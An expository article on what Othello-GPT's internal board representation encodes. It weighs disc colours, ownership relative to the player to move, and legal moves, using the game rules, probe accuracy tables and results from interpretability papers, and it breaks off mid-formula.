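# What Othello-GPT's board representation is about: disc colours, ownership relative to the player to move, or legal moves

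## Othello, Othello-GPT and how its internal states are read

Othello-GPT is a small neural network that predicts the next move in games of the board game Othello. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained it only on lists of moves, without showing it a board or the rules, and then searched its internal states for traces of the board. A general question about networks that learn by continuing sequences, especially language models, is whether they pick up only statistical regularities in the sequences or also form an internal model of whatever produced them. This is hard to test with natural language because nobody can write down the full state of the world behind a sentence, whereas anyone can record the contents of every square on an Othello board after each move.

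### The game

Two players, Black and White, share an eight-by-eight board and a stock of discs that are black on one side and white on the other. Columns carry the letters a to h, and rows the numbers 1 to 8 from the top. The game starts with white discs on d4 and e5 and black discs on d5 and e4, and Black moves first. Asterisks mark the squares open to Black:

```
   a b c d e f g h
1  . . . . . . . .
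2  . . . . . . . .
3  . . . * . . . .
4  . . * W B . . .
5  . . . B W * . .
6  . . . . * . . .
7  . . . . . . . .
8  . . . . . . . .
```

A player moves by placing a disc on an empty square so that an unbroken line of opposing discs lies between the new disc and another of the player's own, along a row, column or diagonal. The player then flips these "flanked" discs to their own colour. Under the United States Othello Association's *Tournament Rules*, a disc that flanks discs in several lines flips all of them.

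Black has four legal first moves: c4, d3, e6 and f5. A disc on c4 traps the white disc on d4 from the left, against the black disc on e4. A disc on d3 traps the same white disc from above, against the black disc on d5. The white disc on e5 can be trapped by a disc on e6, against e4, or by one on f5, against d5. From any other square next to a white disc, the line of white discs ends at an empty square, so nothing flips and the move is illegal.

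In the sample game in the World Othello Federation's *Official rules for the game Othello*, Black's move to c4 turns the disc on d4 black. White can then play c3, e3 or c5. White chooses c3, which flanks d4 on the diagonal between c3 and e5, and d4 turns white again. It has changed colour twice in two moves, though neither player placed a disc there. A move can also change discs much further away. If Black has a disc on h1 and White holds b1 to g1, a black disc placed on a1 turns all six white discs black, including the one six squares away on g1. The colour of a square therefore depends on moves made elsewhere, sometimes long after the square was first filled. Whether a square is empty is simpler, because an occupied square never becomes empty again.

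A player must make a legal move if there is one and otherwise passes. The game ends when neither side can move, and the side with more discs wins. Since four squares start out full, a game has at most 60 moves.

*From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) divides legality into three conditions: the square must be empty, the new disc must flank at least one opposing disc, and it must be that player's turn. After c4, a disc on c3 flanks d4 if White plays it but flanks nothing if Black does. Which squares are legal therefore depends on the side to move (the player whose turn it is) as well as the arrangement of discs.

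### What the network learned from

Li and colleagues assigned a token, a code number like an entry in a dictionary, to each of the 60 squares on which a player can place a disc. A game becomes a list of up to 60 such numbers. The list does not name the players or show which discs flipped. It does not mark passes either: when one side forfeits a turn, the same colour moves twice in a row, so an odd or even move count usually gives the side to move but not always. (Readers who go back to Li and colleagues will find the opening moves given as C5, D6, E3 and F4. Their board is a mirror image of the official one, and the game on it is the same.)

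The network is a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. It has eight layers, with eight attention heads in each, and represents each move with 512 numbers. Its roughly 25 million adjustable parameters are tiny in number by the standards of language models. All of them start at random values, including those that represent the tokens, so nothing in the design encodes that c4 is next to c5.

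Li and colleagues generated 20 million games of random legal moves for training and nearly 3.8 million more for testing. At every point in a game, the network assigns each square a probability of being the next move, and training adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the move actually played. Because the moves are random, the best possible prediction gives each of the *k* legal moves a probability of 1/*k* and every other move zero. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes the trained network as approximating this uniform distribution. In the games Nanda examined in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, legal moves typically had a log-probability near −2 (about 13%), while illegal ones were around −11 (about one in 60,000). Training does not reward good play, because the training signal at each step depends on the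 board only through the set of legal next moves.

Li and colleagues measured success by checking whether the network's most probable move was legal. It was illegal in 0.01% of cases, compared with 93.29% before training. For a version they trained on human championship games, the figure was 5.17%. This higher error rate could be due to the smaller size of the championship collection, which has only about 140,000 games, to its players choosing moves in order to win, or to both.

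Checking only the network's top prediction is a lenient test. Cao and colleagues generated 1,000 games by sampling each move in proportion to its predicted probability, so unlikely moves were sometimes chosen. Every move was legal in 885 of the games, which implies that roughly 0.2% of moves were illegal.

Li and colleagues tested whether the network had simply memorised games. They removed one of the four opening moves from the training set, and with it a quarter of all possible games, and trained a fresh network on 20 million of the remaining games. Its error rate was 0.02%. Memorising whole move lists cannot explain this result, because the network had never seen the lists that began with the missing move. The test is weaker evidence against memorised positions because, as Li and colleagues note, different orders of moves can lead to the same board, so some positions from the withheld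 games may have appeared in training. Many shortcuts that involve neither memorising games nor fully reconstructing the board also remain possible.

### Inside the network

A transformer turns each token into a vector, here a list of 512 numbers, and carries the vectors for all the moves through its layers side by side. The vector for a given move, as it stands at any layer, is the residual stream at that move. Each layer reads the vector and adds something to it, so earlier contents stay in place unless a later layer cancels them. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, write one layer as two additions:

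```
x_mid  = x + (sum of the outputs of the eight attention heads)
x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)
```

Attention heads carry information from earlier moves to later ones. At each move, a head assigns a weight to that move and every earlier one, extracts information from their vectors, and adds the weighted sum to the current move's vector. It cannot use later moves, so the prediction after move 10 depends only on moves 1 to 10.

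The MLP (multilayer perceptron) in each layer of Othello-GPT has 2,048 neurons and processes each move's vector separately. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the vector's 512 numbers and applies a fixed function that brings most negative values close to zero. It then multiplies its own fixed pattern of 512 numbers by the result and adds the product to the stream. After the eighth layer, the output layer computes one weighted sum per token, which gives each square a score. The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

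This design makes the board awkward to compute. A person or an ordinary program would update the previous position after each move. Nanda points out that a transformer has no such loop, and that with eight layers and up to 60 moves it cannot spend a layer on each move, so it has to work out every position from the whole move list in a few steps. Long-range flips make this harder still. Before anyone examined the network, it was quite possible that it relied on simpler rules of thumb and did not represent the board at all.

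### Probes and interventions

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a chosen quantity from the residual stream of an already trained network, whose weights stay fixed. To build one for the board, a researcher replays many games in an ordinary Othello program, records the true state of each square after each move, and pairs these labels with the network's residual stream vectors at the same points. The researcher then trains the probe on some of the games and tests it on the rest.

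A linear probe uses only weighted sums. For one square with three possible states, it is

p(x) = softmax(*W*x)

where x is the vector of 512 numbers and *W* is a table with three rows of 512 weights, one row per state. Each row picks out a direction in the space of possible vectors, and the probe reports the state whose direction best matches x. For the whole board this makes 64 × 3 = 192 directions, as Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, count them.

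A nonlinear probe puts a hidden layer in between:

p(x) = softmax(*W*₁ ReLU(*W*₂x))

ReLU replaces every negative number with zero, which lets the probe combine features in ways no weighted sum can. For instance, it can output "black" when exactly one of two signals is present. The probe can also compute part of the board state itself instead of only reading it from the network. Nanda describes the extreme case of a probe powerful enough to extract the list of moves from the vector and then compute the board from them. Such a probe's success would reveal very little about the network.

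Researchers choose the labels, which can be colours, owners or something else. Cao and colleagues, for example, trained a probe to predict whether the move just played was legal. The choice strongly affects accuracy, since a linear probe for Othello-GPT reaches about 99% with the labels "mine", "theirs" and "empty", but only about 75% with "black", "white" and "empty".

An intervention changes the residual stream on purpose and lets the remaining layers run on the altered vector. In its simplest form it adds a multiple of a probe's direction:

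x′ = x + α *w*/‖*w*‖

Here *w* is the direction for a statement such as "e4 belongs to the opponent", ‖*w*‖ is its length, and α sets the size of the change. Li and colleagues used a nonlinear probe, which gave them no single direction to add, so they adjusted x in small steps until the probe's output matched the board they wanted. In both cases, the experimenter uses the rules to work out which moves would be legal on the altered board and compares them with the network's new predictions. In these experiments, the predictions mostly matched the moves legal on the altered board.

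*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* uses the example of a crow to explain the two methods.

In this 2025 paper, a crow sits outside a window while two people play Othello inside. It can hear the moves but not see the board, and starts calling out moves that are nearly always legal. Someone inspects its perch, finds what looks like a model of the game, and rearranges the pieces. When the crow returns, it calls a move that is legal only in the rearranged position. Inspecting the perch corresponds to probing, and rearranging the pieces corresponds to intervening.

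### Why reading is not enough

A probe may find information that plays no part in the model's predictions, so an intervention is needed to test whether the model uses it. In Othello-GPT, the move list determines the board, so any vector that preserves the moves also preserves the full board state in some form. A probe can show that this information is in an accessible format. But Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, warns that a high probe score can reflect what could already be inferred from simple facts about the input. For example, whether a square is occupied follows from whether its token has appeared in the move list.

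Even if the network has computed the quantity, later layers may ignore it, because it may be a by-product of some other calculation. Work on other networks shows that this happens. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) recounts a 2021 study by Elazar and colleagues, who removed a property from a network's internal states and measured how much its behaviour changed. How well a probe could read the property did not correlate with how much the task depended on it. In the experiments in *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), deleting features that only the probe relied on changed a model's output much less than deleting features that mattered to both probe and model. Interventions can test whether a network uses what a probe reads. Nanda and colleagues give this as their reason for running them, since probing by itself is "correlational,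 not causal".

A successful intervention shows that the network's predictions depend on a certain pattern in the residual stream, but not what that pattern represents. In the sample game, the network produces one vector after c4 and another after c3. Between these two positions, the disc on d4 turns from black to white, but it belongs to the opponent of the side to move both times, because the turn has also changed. The disc on e4 stays black and goes from "theirs" to "mine". The legal moves, which are all that the training signal depended on, change from c3, e3 and c5 for White to c2, d3, e6 and f5 for Black. The same activations can therefore be described as tracking the colours of the discs, their ownership relative to the side to move, or the legal moves, and it remains open which of these, if any, the network represents internally.

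## Stating the three candidate targets and where they differ

The target of a representation is the thing or domain it is about. The structure inside Othello-GPT has three candidate targets. The absolute board labels each square black, white or empty. The relative board labels each square mine, theirs or empty, where "mine" belongs to the side to move. The legal-move set contains only the squares where that side may now place a disc. An experiment can favour one candidate over another only where the two differ, which happens less often than their names suggest. The derivations in this section are original and use only the rules of the game; definitions and results from the literature are attributed by name.

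### Colour, ownership and legality as formulas

Give every square s a number b_s: +1 for a black disc, −1 for a white disc and 0 if the square is empty. Let p be +1 if Black will place the next disc and −1 if White will. The absolute board b is the list of all 64 numbers b_s. Multiplying each of them by p gives the relative board r:

```
r_s = p × b_s
```

In r, +1 means "mine", −1 means "theirs" and 0 still means empty. r equals b when Black is to move and −b when White is to move. The definition of p also covers passes, because p refers to the opponent when a player has no legal move.

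*MetaOthello* (2026) defines a family of Othello-like games by a starting board, a validation rule that maps a board to its legal moves, and an update rule that maps a board and a move to the next board. Its boards record only colours. Legality also depends on whose turn it is, so the validation rule needs the side to move, p, as well, or a board that already includes it, as r does.

In symbols, square s is legal if the following holds for at least one of the eight directions u and some run of n opposing discs (n at least 1):

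```
b_s = 0
b_(s+u) = ... = b_(s+nu) = −p
b_(s+(n+1)u) = p
```

Multiply each line by p. Since p × p = 1, the result is

```
r_s = 0
r_(s+u) = ... = r_(s+nu) = −1
r_(s+(n+1)u) = +1
```

and p has disappeared. Legality depends on the colours and the turn only through r, so the legal-move set can be written as L(r). For White's c3 after c4, the three lines read: c3 is 0, d4 is −1, e5 is +1.

This lets a network that works from the relative board r check the same 960 patterns for both players. The 960 patterns are the ways a move can flank discs on an eight-by-eight board, counting every playable square, direction and run length. (A queen has 1,456 moves on an empty chessboard, summed over all starting squares. Subtracting the 420 moves to a neighbouring square, which leave no room for a disc in between, and the 76 longer moves from the four centre squares, which are never empty, leaves 960.)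 A network that worked directly from colours would need 1,920 patterns, 960 for each player, or an extra step to convert colours into ownership. Because one set of weights can serve both players, there is reason to expect a network to use the relative board, but this doesn't prove that training finds that solution.

The formula also covers moves that break only the turn rule, which Cao and colleagues define as illegal moves that would have been legal for the opponent. These are the squares in L(−r) that are not in L(r), since reversing every sign of r makes the opponent the player to move.

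Board updates can also be written in terms of r. After a move, the new disc and all flanked discs become +1, then every sign reverses because the opponent is now to move. If the opponent has no legal move but the original player does, the signs reverse again. This procedure doesn't use colour, so r determines the legal moves both now and after any continuation.

*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) takes this whole process as the target, which consists of a rule for updating boards and a constraint on which moves are legal. The legal next moves are one property of that target. On this view, a network that represents only the legal moves captures less of the same system than one that represents the board. This does not decide between colours and ownership, because the process runs equally well on b with p or on r.

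### The two boards carry the same information unless someone passes

Suppose that nobody has passed. The number of discs N is then four plus the number of moves played, so Black is to move whenever N is even:

```
N = sum of |r_s| over all squares
p = (−1)^N
b_s = p × r_s
```

If there are no passes, the number of discs on the board determines whose turn it is. Anyone who has the relative board r can therefore count its discs and recover every colour, and anyone who has the colour board b can recover r in the same way. This means that an internal state containing the information in one board also contains the information in the other.

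Colour and ownership can still differ in format, meaning how easily a simple operation can read them. If a network stores p along one direction in its residual stream and r_s along another, a linear probe for colour would need a weighted sum w₁p + w₂r_s + c that is positive when the disc is black and negative when it is white. The disc is black when p and r_s are both +1 or both −1. The sums for these two cases add up to 2c, so c must be positive. The disc is white when p and r_s have opposite signs, and the sums for those two cases also add up to 2c, so c must be negative. Since c cannot be both, no such weighted sum exists. By the same argument, a linear probe could not recover ownership from a network that stores b_s and p along separate directions. A linear probe can therefore give evidence about which format a network uses, although the network could also store both.

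The formats also differ in how they change over time. Most discs are not flipped on a given move, and an unflipped disc keeps its value in the absolute board b but changes sign in the relative board r.

A test that checks only whether a network treats two positions as the same or different cannot show whether the network represents disc colours or ownership relative to the player to move. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) make this point in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* about their own method, which fine-tunes a network on small invented tasks and examines which positions receive matching answers. They note that linear probes give different results for the standard board and for a version that swaps the colours depending on whose turn it is, while their method gives the same result for both because it depends only on whether two states are equal.

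Passes break the equivalence. After k passes, p = (−1)^(N+k), and r does not determine whether k is odd or even. A single relative board therefore fits two absolute boards with opposite disc colours, one with Black to move and one with White to move. Both have the same legal continuations, so training on move lists never rewards a network for knowing which board is the real one. The colours alone also no longer always determine whose turn it is, and this does matter for predicting moves.

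The word "mine" is also ambiguous in games with passes. Nanda and colleagues assign labels by turn parity, meaning whether the timestep is odd or even, while Garg describes the labels as relative to the player to move. The two conventions agree until the first pass, then give every disc opposite labels until a second pass makes them agree again. A network that follows parity would look the same as one that follows the actual player to move in any game without a pass, so only behaviour after passes can distinguish them.

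### Different boards with the same legal moves

The legal-move set is a function of the relative board, but the board is not a function of the legal-move set. The second move of the game already shows this. Black can open with d3 or with c4, and asterisks mark White's legal replies:

```
after d3               after c4
   a b c d e f            a b c d e f
2  . . . . . .         2  . . . . . .
3  . . * B * .         3  . . * . * .
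4  . . . B B .         4  . . B B B .
5  . . * B W .         5  . . * B W .
6  . . . . . .         6  . . . . . .
```

The boards differ on two squares, but White's legal moves are c3, e3 and c5 in both. If it were Black's turn, Black's legal moves would be e6, f5 and f6 in both, so even the two players' moves together do not distinguish the boards.

Suppose White now plays c3. In both games this turns d4 white, and the two positions then part company:

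| Opening | White's reply | Black's legal moves |
|---|---|---|
| d3 | c3 | b3, c4, e6, f5 |
| c4 | c3 | c2, d3, e6, f5 |

In the table, the same legal-move set followed by the same move leads to two different legal-move sets, so the current set is not enough to predict later ones. A program that stored only "c3, e3 or c5" could not determine which of the two rows applied.

The legal moves can also stay the same for another turn. After either opening, Black's legal moves are f2, f3, f4, f5 and f6 if White replies e3, and b6, c6, d6, e6 and f6 if White replies c5. Only White's third possible reply, c3, gives Black different legal moves after the two openings.

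Vafa and colleagues call the grouping of boards by their legal moves the "next-token coarsening" of the state. They propose it as a rival explanation of what a trained network has learned, and their measurements of this grouping bear directly on the third candidate, legal moves.

How much a legal-move set reveals about the board depends on the game. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives an extreme example from Connect-4, in which players drop discs into seven columns. In the paper's version, play continues until the grid is full, and any column with space left is a legal move. A predictor that always gives each column a probability of 1/7 uses no information about the board, yet if the columns are 1,000 rows high, it predicts a valid move in more than 99% of states. This strategy would not work in Othello, because the legal squares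 keep changing and depend on discs across the board. Othello's legal-move set contains less information than the board, but that does not make it easy to compute without the board.

The d3/c4 example would rule out a representation of legal moves alone in a system that carried nothing else from one move to the next. But a transformer has access to the whole move list at every step, and the list still contains d3 or c4. It could in principle work out each set of legal moves afresh without keeping a board. Finding the legal-move set inside the network would not count against the other candidates either. Because the output layer only takes weighted sums, any network that predicts well must have the legal moves in a simple format by the final layer. The question is whether earlier stages contain something more detailed, from which the network derives the legal moves.

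The training signal, which depends only on the legal-move set, seems to favour the coarse answer. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, explain why it does not favour it exclusively. They call a feature useless for next-token prediction if some optimal predictor of the next token does without it. In Othello these are the squares that do not affect the current legal moves. There are two routes by which training can still produce such features:

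- Through the attention heads, an error at move 20 can adjust what the network stores at move 10. Rofin and colleagues call this pre-caching.
- The same weights run at every move. A computation that training builds because it helps in one position also runs in positions where it does not help, which they call circuit sharing.

To measure the two routes, they trained their own transformer on random Othello games, repeated the run with the same random seed and data, and split each update into its direct, pre-cached and shared parts. They then estimated how far each part moved the network towards its final code for a square. For squares that affected the legal moves, the direct part had a clearly positive influence (95% confidence interval 2.85 to 12.38 on their scale). For squares that did not, its interval was −4.69 to 2.74, which includes zero, but the intervals for the other two parts were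 positive, at 0.55 to 3.05 for pre-caching and 2.93 to 9.91 for circuit sharing. Linear probes were less accurate on these squares than on the ones that affected the legal moves, and the gap grew with depth. So next-move training does lead the network to represent more of the board than the current legal moves depend on, though the effect is weaker for squares that don't affect those moves.

Whether a square affects the legal moves also depends on how its state is changed. In the position after d3, removing the disc on d3 leaves White's legal moves unchanged, whereas turning it white would add d6 and f5. So even if removing the disc doesn't change the network's predictions, the network may still use the state of that square.

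### Future-equivalence

Between the board and the legal-move set lies a fourth way of sorting positions, which keeps exactly what matters for all later moves. Call two positions future-equivalent if they allow exactly the same legal continuations at every later depth. Writing F(r) for the set of all legal move lists that can follow r, two positions r and r′ are future-equivalent when

```
F(r) = F(r′)
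```

The positions after d3 and c4 are not future-equivalent, because White's c3 followed by Black's b3 is legal in the first and illegal in the second. One such continuation of any length is enough to show this, and the shortest one here has two moves.

This is the Myhill–Nerode relation of automata theory, the study of abstract machines that move between states as they read symbols. As Vafa and colleagues state it in their 2024 paper, two sequences are equivalent under a language if every possible suffix either completes both to a valid sequence or completes neither. By the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a finite automaton can recognise a language exactly when the number of equivalence classes is finite, and the smallest such automaton has one state per class. Othello has finitely many classes because its games are finite in length and number. A system that updates its memory move by move and must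 always know which moves are legal therefore has to remember at least which class the current game belongs to.

*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2026) defines a world model for chess in similar terms, without mentioning a board. The model is a function W that assigns to each list of moves the set of its valid one-move continuations. The value of W for one list corresponds to the legal-move set, and its values for all extensions of that list determine the future-equivalence class. The claim that "it represents only the legal moves" can therefore be modest or strong, depending on whether it means the legal moves now or in every possible future.

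Future-equivalence can merge boards late in the game, when discs stop affecting later moves. All finished games are equivalent, whatever the final arrangement of discs, because no moves follow. Boards on which only a1 is empty fall into two classes: those where at least one player can play there and those where neither can.

The colour of the disc on f5 does not affect whether a move on a1, the only empty square, is legal. That move can only flank discs along row 1, column a and the long diagonal to h8, and f5 is on none of them. These three lines contain 21 discs, so the colours of the other 42 cannot influence any later move. Those colours can determine who wins, but the move lists do not record the winner.

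The same reasoning works with several empty squares. A move depends on, and flips, only discs that share a row, column or diagonal with the square it fills. If a disc shares no such line with any remaining empty square, no later move can depend on its colour or change it. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, because a disc that does share a line with an empty square may also be irrelevant to later moves. Early in the game, with empty squares on all sides, no disc meets the condition.

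A network that stopped tracking these discs would still predict moves without error, but it would fail a test that covered all 64 squares. Nanda and colleagues suggest that simpler circuits may be enough to predict legal moves in endgames. Future-equivalence limits how much information a network could drop without losing accuracy.

The merging also affects how to score a network. One test in the 2024 paper by Vafa and colleagues checks whether the model finds continuations that are legal from one state but not from another. The theorem guarantees that such continuations exist for any two different states of the smallest automaton. An automaton with one state per Othello board is not the smallest, because some late boards have exactly the same legal continuations, so the test has nothing to find when it compares them. The effect on scores is probably small, since two boards from random games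 will usually differ in which squares are empty.

### From the finest candidate to the coarsest

Each step in the following chain can discard information and never adds any:

```
(b, p)  →  r  →  F(r)  →  L(r)
```

The first step loses no information in games without passes, but after a pass it can lose the absolute colours. The second step merges boards that have the same possible continuations. The third step keeps only the first move of each continuation, so it merges the positions after d3 and c4, which have the same legal moves.

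Perfect prediction of legal moves cannot show which of the three candidates a network's internal states represent. Vafa and colleagues (2024) prove that a model generates exactly the valid sequences if, after every valid sequence, it gives positive probability to exactly the valid next tokens. Two networks that achieved this would accept the same games, even if one kept a full board and the other recomputed the legal moves from the list of past moves each time. Telling the candidates apart requires evidence from inside the network, from its errors, or from how it behaves on a new task.

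| Candidates | Where they differ | Observation that could separate them |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute board and relative board | In format; in information only through passes | Which labels a linear probe can read; whether the code for an unflipped disc reverses with the turn; what happens after a pass |
| Either board and the future-equivalence class | Late positions with discs that no later move depends on | Whether the network still keeps track of the colours of such discs |
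| Either board and the legal-move set | Different boards with the same legal moves now | Whether the network has a code for each square, and whether changing one disc affects different moves depending on the discs around it |
| Future-equivalence class and legal-move set | Positions such as those after d3 and c4 | Whether the network groups positions by all their continuations or only by the next move |

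For the last two rows, evidence of a board representation would have to be differences in the network's vectors that depend on the discs, regardless of which moves put them there. Finding that the vectors differ between two positions with the same legal moves is not enough. The vectors after d3 and c4 differ from the start because the network has just received two different tokens.

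## Reading the board from activations: the choice of labels and baseline

Li and colleagues trained probes to read the absolute board, with each square labelled black, white or empty, from the residual stream after each of the eight layers. Linear probes got at least 20.4% of squares wrong at every layer, not much better than the 26.7% for a linear probe on an untrained network with random weights. Nonlinear probes with one hidden layer got 11.3% wrong after the first layer and only 1.7% after the seventh. On the untrained network they got at least 25.4% wrong, close to the linear probe's rate, so the improvement came from how training had changed the activations.

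A probe that always answers "empty" gives these numbers a scale. After moves 1 to 59 the board holds between 5 and 63 discs, 34 on average, which leaves 30 of the 64 squares empty. The constant answer is therefore right about 47% of the time. (Li and colleagues give its error rate as 52.95% in their main text and as 47% in a footnote, where they seem to have written down the accuracy.)

The 2022 paper concluded that any board representation in the network "does not have a simple linear form". Nanda thought the network might instead represent simpler quantities linearly, which the probe's hidden layer might then combine into black, white and empty. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the same worry about the 2022 probes. Nanda recounts a discussion, before the answer was known, in which Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher, predicted an underlying linear representation, while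 Martin Wattenberg, a co-author of the 2022 paper, thought the representation was genuinely nonlinear.

### A neuron that swapped colours

In March 2023 Nanda took the first 30 moves of a game and replaced the last one with a different legal move, which made one square go from legal to illegal. He then ran the model on the altered game, copying in activations from the original run one neuron at a time, to find which neurons restored the square's score. Neuron 1393 in layer 5 alone restored about 75% of the difference in score between the two runs.

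He next collected the 30 positions, out of 3,000, in which this neuron was most active. In some, the square he calls D1 (his numbering starts at zero) was white and its diagonal neighbour E2 was black, and in others the colours were swapped. Within a game, the neuron was active on every second move, the odd moves in some games and the even moves in others. When Nanda reversed the sign of every disc on alternate moves, the pattern became uniform, with an opposing disc on D1 and a disc of the side to move on E2. This makes C0, the next square along the diagonal, a legal move if it is empty, so the neuron responds to one of the 960 flanking patterns counted in the previous section. The match is not exact, because the neuron stayed inactive in some positions that contained the pattern.

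This suggested why linear probes had failed. A probe trained on all moves needs a single direction for "black", but the network's direction for it might change from one move to the next. Nanda therefore trained one probe only on positions with Black to play and another only on positions with White to play, still using the labels black, white and empty. Both were nearly perfectly accurate. Each also worked well on the other player's positions once he swapped its black and white answers, though less well in the corners, and the two probes' directions were nearly exact opposites. He left out games with passes and the first and last few moves of each game, which made the task somewhat easier than Li and colleagues' task.

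Nanda and colleagues then trained a single linear probe on all moves with the labels mine, theirs and empty. These are their accuracies in percent, where x⁰ is the start of the residual stream and later rows follow successive layers:

| Point in the stream | Linear probe, colour labels | Nonlinear probe, colour labels | Linear probe, mine/theirs labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| x⁰ | 62.2 | 63.4 | 90.9 |
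| x¹ | 74.8 | 88.6 | 94.8 |
| x² | 74.9 | 93.3 | 97.2 |
| x³ | 75.0 | 96.3 | 98.3 |
| x⁴ | 75.0 | 97.5 | 99.0 |
| x⁵ | 74.9 | 98.3 | 99.4 |
| x⁶ | 74.8 | 98.7 | 99.6 |
| x⁷ | 74.4 | 98.3 | 99.5 |

The last column appears to sit one row too high. At x⁰ no attention head has run yet, so the vector contains only the latest move and its place in the list, which is not enough to recover 90.9% of the board. In the same paper, a probe at that point gets only 76.8% on the easier question of whether a square is empty. A replication by Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, supports this reading. They trained their own eight-layer network and, with the labels mine and yours, got 90.8% after the first layer, 94.8% after the second and 99.5% after the last three. Each entry in the last column should therefore be compared with the colour entries one row further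 down. With that correction, the linear probe for ownership is still slightly more accurate after every layer than the nonlinear probe for colour, and far more accurate than the linear probe for colour.

The same paper has two baselines. Choosing the most common state of each square at each stage of the game gives 61.8%, which is a sensible minimum. A probe on an untrained network scored 34% to 37%. Always answering "empty" does better, so we can learn little from this second baseline about what a probe could recover from an untrained network.

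In the network of Hazineh and colleagues, linear probes for black and white had an accuracy between 74.9% and 75.8% at every layer, so the gap between the black/white and mine/yours labels is not specific to one trained network. *MetaOthello* reports that linear probes can also read mine, yours and empty in networks trained on variants of Othello with altered rules, though with lower accuracy in early layers and in networks that had learned two games at once.

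### Why one linear probe fails on colour

In the previous section's notation, a square's colour is the product of the side to move and the square's owner relative to that side, b_s = p × r_s. Unless someone passes, p changes sign at every move, so r_s must also change sign for any disc that keeps its colour.

The sample game shows this on e4. After c4 and c3, let Black play d3, which flips only d4. The disc on e4 stays black and the disc on e5 stays white throughout:

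| Position | Side to move | p | e4 (black) | e5 (white) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| after c4 | White | −1 | theirs, r = −1 | mine, r = +1 |
| after c3 | Black | +1 | mine, r = +1 | theirs, r = −1 |
| after d3 | White | −1 | theirs, r = −1 | mine, r = +1 |

Suppose the network stores the owner of each square along a fixed direction, so that a weighted sum of the vector's entries equals r_s. A probe for ownership can use that sum directly. A probe for colour that treats positive values as black labels both discs correctly after c3, but labels both incorrectly after c4 and after d3. Reversing the sign swaps the correct and incorrect positions, and adding a constant doesn't help either, because +1 corresponds to a black disc in one row and a white disc in the next.

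Over many games, training has nothing to hold on to. For an occupied square,

```
b_s × r_s = p × r_s × r_s = p
```

and p is +1 about as often as −1. The average product of colour and stored ownership is therefore close to zero, and so is the weight that a linear colour probe learns to put on the stored value. Adding p as a second input does not rescue it, for the reason given in the previous section: no weighted sum of p and r_s separates black from white.

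Such a probe can still find out which squares are empty, because emptiness does not change sign with the turn. By the middle of the first layer, after the attention heads have run but before the MLP, a linear probe of Nanda and colleagues separates empty from occupied squares with 98.9% accuracy. In the test games of Garg, 46% of squares are empty and 54% are occupied. A probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colours of the discs by tossing a coin would score

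```
0.46 + 0.54 / 2 = 0.73
```

Garg measured an accuracy of 0.745 for the linear probe with black and white labels. If that probe gets all the empty squares right, it gets the colour of 53% of the discs right, only three points better than tossing a coin. Weak regularities, such as a square's usual colour at a certain stage of the game, could account for the difference. The same calculation gives 97% for the linear probe with mine and theirs labels, which scored 0.986. The linear probes of Li and colleagues reached 79.6%, several points above the later measurements, and coin-tossing explains that figure less well.

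A hidden layer removes the obstacle. With ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero, a probe can compute colour from p and r_s using four hidden units per square:

```
black = ReLU( r_s + p − 1) + ReLU(−r_s − p − 1)
white = ReLU( r_s − p − 1) + ReLU(−r_s + p − 1)
```

For e4 after c4, both r_s and p are −1, so the score for black is 0 + 1 and the score for white is 0. After c3 both are +1 and black again gets 1. An empty square gets 0 for both colours. This function is an exclusive or (XOR), because a disc is white if exactly one of the statements "Black is to move" and "this disc is mine" is true. Nanda suggested that the nonlinear probe of 2022 had learned something like it. This is still a conjecture, but it fits the way accuracy depends on training data. A colour probe needs examples to learn the product of r_s and p, which ownership labels make unnecessary. Garg trained on about 4,700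 positions per square, fewer than the earlier studies, and the nonlinear colour probe reached only 0.892, while the linear ownership probe reached 0.986 on the same positions.

Othello-GPT represents colour as linearly as ownership when the side to move is fixed, because "mine" then always refers to the same colour, black on Black's turns and white on White's. Nanda found this with separate probes for the two players' turns. The choice of labels matters only when one set of probe weights is used for both, so the common summary that Othello-GPT represents ownership linearly but colour nonlinearly is easy to overstate. The probes show that the code for an unflipped disc reverses along a fixed direction each time the turn changes.

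That result rules out the possibility that the network also stores disc colours along fixed directions of their own. A linear colour probe would detect such directions no matter what else the vector contained, but it finds almost nothing at any layer. The probe would miss a second copy of the board in a nonlinear format, and looking for one requires tracing the network's computations.

### Which player "mine" refers to

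Each vector in the residual stream belongs to a move one player has just made, and the network uses it to predict the other player's next move, so "mine" could refer to either player. Probe accuracy is the same under both conventions, because swapping the labels on every position only swaps two rows of the probe's weights. The choice matters when pushing a disc's representation towards "mine" and predicting which moves become legal.

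Nanda defines "my" discs as those of the player whose turn it is. Garg and Cao and colleagues also use the player to move, and Hazineh and colleagues use the colour to play. Nanda and colleagues are less clear, referring to the current player and calling black "mine" on odd timesteps. Black is about to play if timestep 5 is the point at which the network predicts the fifth move, but has just played if it is the vector of the fifth move. Lee and colleagues, whose paper shares two authors with that one, use the same rule because it is Black's turn on odd timesteps. All of these studies can therefore be read as using the side to move.

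Nanda and colleagues count moves to determine whose turn it is, whereas Cao and colleagues replay each game on a board. The two methods can disagree only after a player passes, which is rare in random games, so average accuracy is weak evidence of which one the network follows.

### How much simple facts about the moves already give away

An accuracy of 75% sounds like partial success. Garg asks how much of such a score is available to someone who never works out which discs flip. The method sets each probe between two reference points. The floor is the accuracy a decoder can reach from a deliberately limited summary of the input, and the ceiling is the best accuracy the full input allows. For Othello the ceiling is exactly 1, because the moves determine the board. The probe's position between them is

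```
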